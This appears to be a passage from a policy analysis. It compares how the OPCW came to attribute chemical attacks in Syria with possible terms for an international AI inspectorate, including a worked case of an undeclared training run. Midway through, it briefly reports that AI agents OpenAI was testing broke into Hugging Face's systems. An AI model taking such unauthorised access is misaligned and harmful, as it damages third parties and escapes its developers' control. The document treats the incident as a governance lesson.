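The Joint Mission dealt with weapons that Syria had declared, but further attacks raised the question of who was using chemical weapons. From 2014, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigated whether attacks had taken place, without naming those responsible. In August 2015 the Security Council created the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify them.

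A year later, the Mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for two chlorine attacks and the armed group Islamic State for one with sulphur mustard, according to Al-Bab. Its mandate lasted only a year at a time, so the Security Council had to agree to each extension. The Council extended it in 2016, but Russia vetoed another extension in October 2017, and the mandate ran out that November.

Neither the OPCW nor its members could keep the Mechanism going, because its power to identify those responsible came from the Security Council. The Fact-Finding Mission carried on, but the Arms Control Association's *Collateral Damage?* pointed out that without the Mechanism, identifying those responsible fell largely to individual governments. An accused state could dismiss a charge from a rival's intelligence service more easily than one from an international investigation.

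OPCW governments responded in June 2018 by voting 82–24, in the vote Russia contested, to have the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019, nineteen months after the Mechanism's mandate ended. It concentrated on cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons had been used, or probably used, and the Mechanism had reached no final conclusion (OPCW, 2026). The team establishes facts but cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention.

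In 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) called this the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member state. The team published its fifth report in January 2026. A Security Council veto could not end the team's work, because its mandate came from the OPCW's own Conference.

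### What the new team gained and lost

OPCW members pay for the new team. Russia complained that the budget had risen by €4 million to fund it. The OPCW expected to raise about €1.3 million more from voluntary contributions in 2019. Orakhelashvili questions whether members must pay for work that, in his view, the Conference had no authority to order.

The International Court of Justice considered a similar question in 1962, when some governments refused to pay for UN peacekeeping. It advised that an expense could still belong to the UN even if the wrong UN organ had authorized the work. Orakhelashvili distinguishes that case because the General Assembly had approved money for particular operations, whereas the OPCW's Conference gave its staff "a blank cheque". But he records that the Conference adopted a 2019 budget that took the team's costs into account, which weakens his distinction.

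His argument about access is stronger. The Security Council had ordered everyone in Syria to cooperate with the Joint Investigative Mechanism and give it access to the places, people and materials it needed. The OPCW cannot impose such an order, and Bashar al-Assad's government refused to let the new team into the country, so it had to rely on evidence the Fact-Finding Mission had already gathered and on what it could obtain outside Syria.

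A joint body can therefore be worth having if the Security Council uses its authority to secure access that would otherwise be refused. The risk is in giving the joint body a task that the inspectorate has no power to continue alone. If the Chemical Weapons Convention had clearly assigned OPCW staff the job of identifying perpetrators, they would still have lost the Council's order for access because of Russia's veto, but they could have continued the work without waiting nineteen months for a replacement.

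## What proposals for an AI body say, and one case under three sets of terms

No worldwide organization can inspect an AI company or check whether a state has kept a promise to limit AI. By December 2026 the UN had a scientific panel and a yearly forum on AI, and officials, researchers and company heads had suggested stronger arrangements. Most of their proposals focus on what an international body should check, with less attention to who would take a breach to the Security Council and who would control the evidence.

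### What the UN has already set up

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance together, without a vote, on 26 August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer. They assess existing research and publish a summary report each year, along with shorter briefs. The Dialogue brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

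Neither can enter a data centre, demand a company's records or find a state in breach, and both deal only with civilian AI. They are part of the UN, unlike the IAEA, the OPCW and the test-ban Commission. The Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether they continue. An inspectorate set up on the same terms would depend on the Assembly for its existence.

The Panel's work has already touched on the Security Council's responsibilities. In September 2026 it examined how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

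Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which called the meeting, argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. If other members accept that argument, the Council could deal with AI as a threat to the peace without waiting for a new treaty.

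### Guterres's call of 23 November 2026

At a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to the Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wants the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to apply them. The next day he told the Security Council that companies that build AI must also be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

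Guterres called for a framework, which need not include a new organization. His list leaves open who would carry out the oversight, whether they could enter a company, who would receive their findings and who would decide whether a state had broken its commitments. Governments could meet his request with terms like those of any of the three existing agreements, or without any inspectors.

He did argue that the UN has the legitimacy to lead, because it is the only body that represents the whole world. But he said that power was moving from states to a few companies, and that the institutions founded after the Second World War were not adequately equipped for this. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press governments.

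### Who would refer a breach, and who would hold the evidence

Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. It recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, both of which the Assembly then created. It did not recommend an agency with inspectors, but thought governments might need to consider an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It did not work out who in such an institution would refer a breach, or who would control confidential findings.

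The UN system's white paper on AI governance, also from 2024, surveyed the UN's existing institutions and legal instruments as possible models. It contains no draft terms for an agreement between the UN and a new body.

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, went further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used to train AI models and verify the cap by tracking AI chips and checking how they are used. In such a design, the coalition's members would presumably see the evidence first and decide how to respond. They would still have to decide what to tell the Security Council and when.

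Company heads and scientists offered the Security Council narrower ideas in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

- **Yoshua Bengio**, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents.
- **Sam Altman**, head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. He also proposed secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share threats.
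- **Dario Amodei**, head of Anthropic, wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced models.

Altman's channels would keep sensitive information within a limited group, while Amodei's systems would give governments more of it. None of these ideas is a rule on referral. Even if companies reported every incident and governments tested every model, someone would still have to decide whether a state had broken an agreement.

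### Coalitions, and doubts about a single agency

The United States objects to putting the UN in charge. An American representative, Lovelace, said the country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. At the Security Council meeting in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Russia wanted each state to set its own controls and any international dialogue to be held between governments and by consensus, Xinhua reported.

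The Center on International Cooperation saw work proceeding in three places at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's own processes. The Paris Call for AI Security is one effort outside the UN. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. He wanted access to markets to depend on accepting its principles, allAfrica reported. A coalition could impose that condition without the Security Council, so no permanent member could veto it. The condition would influence a company only if the coalition's markets mattered to that company.

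Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her country should have a "kill switch" to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency, and wanted to make this a condition of buying them. A single government could use such a switch to protect itself from a service it had bought, but this would not stop a company from training a dangerous model elsewhere.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp found in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that a central body could have more political power and avoid duplicated work, but might also be slow and hard to change. Strict rules would make it harder to persuade states to join. They thought a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than leaving the work divided. This warning also applies to relationship agreements, which are hard to change.

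### The case: an undeclared training run

Suppose 120 states have joined a treaty banning any AI training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An AI body run by a board of 36 member governments verifies the limit. In one member state, a company operates a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips. The company has declared that it uses the chips only to answer customers' questions, but inspectors discover that the centre drew nearly full power for 70 days while serving few customers.

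Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of that speed on average, the total was:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 70 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations

That is more than twice the limit, but electricity records cannot prove a breach. If the chips achieved less than about 16 per cent of their top speed, the total was below 10²⁶. The chips might also have trained several smaller models, each within the limit. The company's logs record which chips worked on which model and for how long. The inspectors read them under a promise of confidentiality and find a single run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

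The board then votes on whether to find a breach and refer it to the UN. Twenty governments vote in favour, six vote against and ten abstain. The table sets out the terms that apply in each version, with the same board throughout. The CTBTO column combines the Preparatory Commission's agreement with the test-ban treaty's rules on breaches, because the Commission cannot inspect or refer anything.

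| | IAEA-type | OPCW-type | CTBTO-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to refer | Majority of those voting | 24 of 36 | 24 of 36 |
| Duty to refer | Yes, after finding a breach | Yes, if the case is grave and urgent | None |
| Whose requests override confidentiality | Security Council, for its work on peace and security | Security Council and General Assembly, as the treaty allows | Any UN organ, as the treaty allows |
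| What the head needs to brief the Security Council | An invitation | An invitation and the board's mandate | An invitation |

### Who must act, and who may block

Under IAEA-type terms, the inspectors report to the head of the staff, who must pass the report to the board. The motion to find a breach passes by 20 votes to 6, since abstentions do not count. The board must then report the breach to the Security Council, the General Assembly and every member of the AI body. The accused government's best chance was to persuade the board to delay its finding, for example by asking for time to question the company.

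The same vote fails under OPCW-type terms because it is four short of the required 24. The ten governments that abstained protect the accused state without having to defend it. Even some supporters of the motion might doubt that the breach is grave and urgent, since the new model has not yet harmed anyone. The full conference of members could still refer the case if two-thirds of those voting agreed. If the AI treaty copied the Chemical Weapons Convention, a special session would need the support of a third of the members and would normally meet within 30 days of the request.

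Under CTBTO-type terms, the staff send the power readings and chip counts to all 120 members but do not declare a breach. Another government can demand an explanation, which the accused state must give within 48 hours. The board may refer the case but does not have to, and 20 votes are again too few.

A government that loses the vote can still take the case to the Security Council on its own under the UN Charter. Its position would be strongest under CTBTO-type terms, because it would already have the inspectors' measurements. But those measurements show only that the chips were running. The proof is in the logs, which a company would probably not let the body share with 120 governments.

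### What the Security Council may see and hear

The logs could reveal the model's size, its training data and techniques that competitors have not discovered. Some of those competitors would probably be based in permanent members of the Security Council.

Under IAEA-type terms, the AI body can describe the breach in its report without attaching the logs. If the Security Council wants them, it must decide collectively to ask, and a permanent member could probably veto the request. OPCW-type terms let the General Assembly ask too, and no state has a veto there. But the AI body would have to follow its treaty when it answered. If the treaty had confidentiality rules like the OPCW's, the Assembly would probably receive a summary unless the accused state agreed to release more.

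Under CTBTO-type terms, the widest range of UN organs can make requests, and the UN must keep the answers confidential. The treaty's own secrecy rules still apply, as they do with the OPCW.

These rights are of little use if the inspectors read the logs at the company's offices and took no copies. The body could report what they had seen, but the accused state could dispute their account. One solution would be for the inspectors to take away a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. The company would keep its secrets, and a later investigator could check that the logs it handed over were the ones the inspectors had read.

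The head of an IAEA-type body could accept an invitation from nine members of the Security Council and describe the power readings, the estimate and the inspectors' conclusion. The head of an OPCW-type body could not accept it, because the 20 governments willing to give a mandate would be too few, but could still speak in a General Assembly committee. The head of a CTBTO-type body would need no mandate, but would be expected to present measurements and leave governments to decide whether a breach had occurred. All three would have to protect the company's secrets.

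### If the Security Council does nothing

Under all three sets of terms, inspectors would keep their right to return to the data centre after a veto, because that right comes from the founding treaty. The members could also respond themselves. IAEA-type rules let the body withdraw its own assistance and demand the return of materials it has supplied. This would matter only if the AI body had something to withdraw, such as access to shared computing power.

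The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty are more useful precedents. Both let the conference of members restrict or suspend a state's rights and recommend collective measures. Under a similar AI treaty, the conference could recommend that members stop selling advanced chips to the state concerned until the company gave up the model. No state would have to comply, but a recommendation backed by the main chip-making countries could hurt the company more than an unenforced demand from the UN.

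### When a company holds the proof

The IAEA and the OPCW also inspect private sites, but the state is responsible for what happens there. Governments keep accounts of nuclear material and collect declarations from chemical companies. In the AI case, the accused government might learn of the training run only when the inspectors reported it.

The Hugging Face breach shows how much an investigation can depend on a company. Five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. OpenAI then brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted that METR's review would be brief and cover a specific set of questions, not the full causes of the incident. An international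 inspectorate would need to choose its own questions and have a right to the records.

A treaty could deal with part of this problem by requiring members to pass laws that bind their companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Those laws could require companies to keep training logs and let inspectors read them. It would be harder to decide which government was responsible if a company had its headquarters in one country, rented chips in another and stored its logs in a third. The treaty would have to say which government must produce the evidence. Otherwise, each could direct the inspectors to the others.

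### When the accused is a permanent member

Guterres told the Barbados summit that two countries and a limited number of companies had the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. If the data centre in the invented case were in the United States or China, the accused state could veto any sanctions against itself. Referral would then put the breach on record and force the state to defend itself in public, but the Security Council could not compel it to do anything.

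The IAEA is a poor guide to this situation because the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the Security Council's five permanent members, as nuclear-armed states, from the duty to accept full inspections. The IAEA therefore mainly inspects governments that cannot veto the Council's decisions. With AI, the governments that most needed inspecting would be among those with a veto.

The OPCW's experience is more encouraging. Its inspectors verified that Russia and the United States destroyed their declared chemical weapons, which Russia finished doing in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Powerful states will evidently accept inspectors when they have agreed to the same obligations as everyone else. But both countries had promised to destroy their stocks, so their cooperation does not show what would happen if a permanent member resisted. It is also no reason to expect the United States to accept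 an AI inspectorate under UN authority, given the position it took in 2026.

### When the facts change within weeks

In the 454 days that the IAEA's Board took to report Iran, the company in the invented case could have completed six more training runs of the same length. It could also have copied the finished model to another country in a few hours. Nuclear material is much harder to move, and IAEA inspectors have found traces of uranium years after the work that left them.

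The test-ban treaty is closer to what an AI body would need, because some evidence of a nuclear explosion, such as radioactive xenon gas, fades within weeks. The treaty therefore allows only days to approve an inspection and get inspectors to the site. An AI treaty could copy these deadlines, but the test-ban treaty sets no deadline for referring a breach, so the decision could still be delayed after a fast inspection.

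In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel said that governments need scientific evidence before they regulate AI, but conclusive proof may come too late for them to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Similarly, a board that waited for complete logs might be certain of the breach only after the model was in use.

The limit would also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Two years after the treaty was signed, a run below 10²⁶ operations might produce a more dangerous model than the one in this case. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes far more slowly. An AI body would have to revise its limit regularly, and a state that had complied with the old one could object each time.
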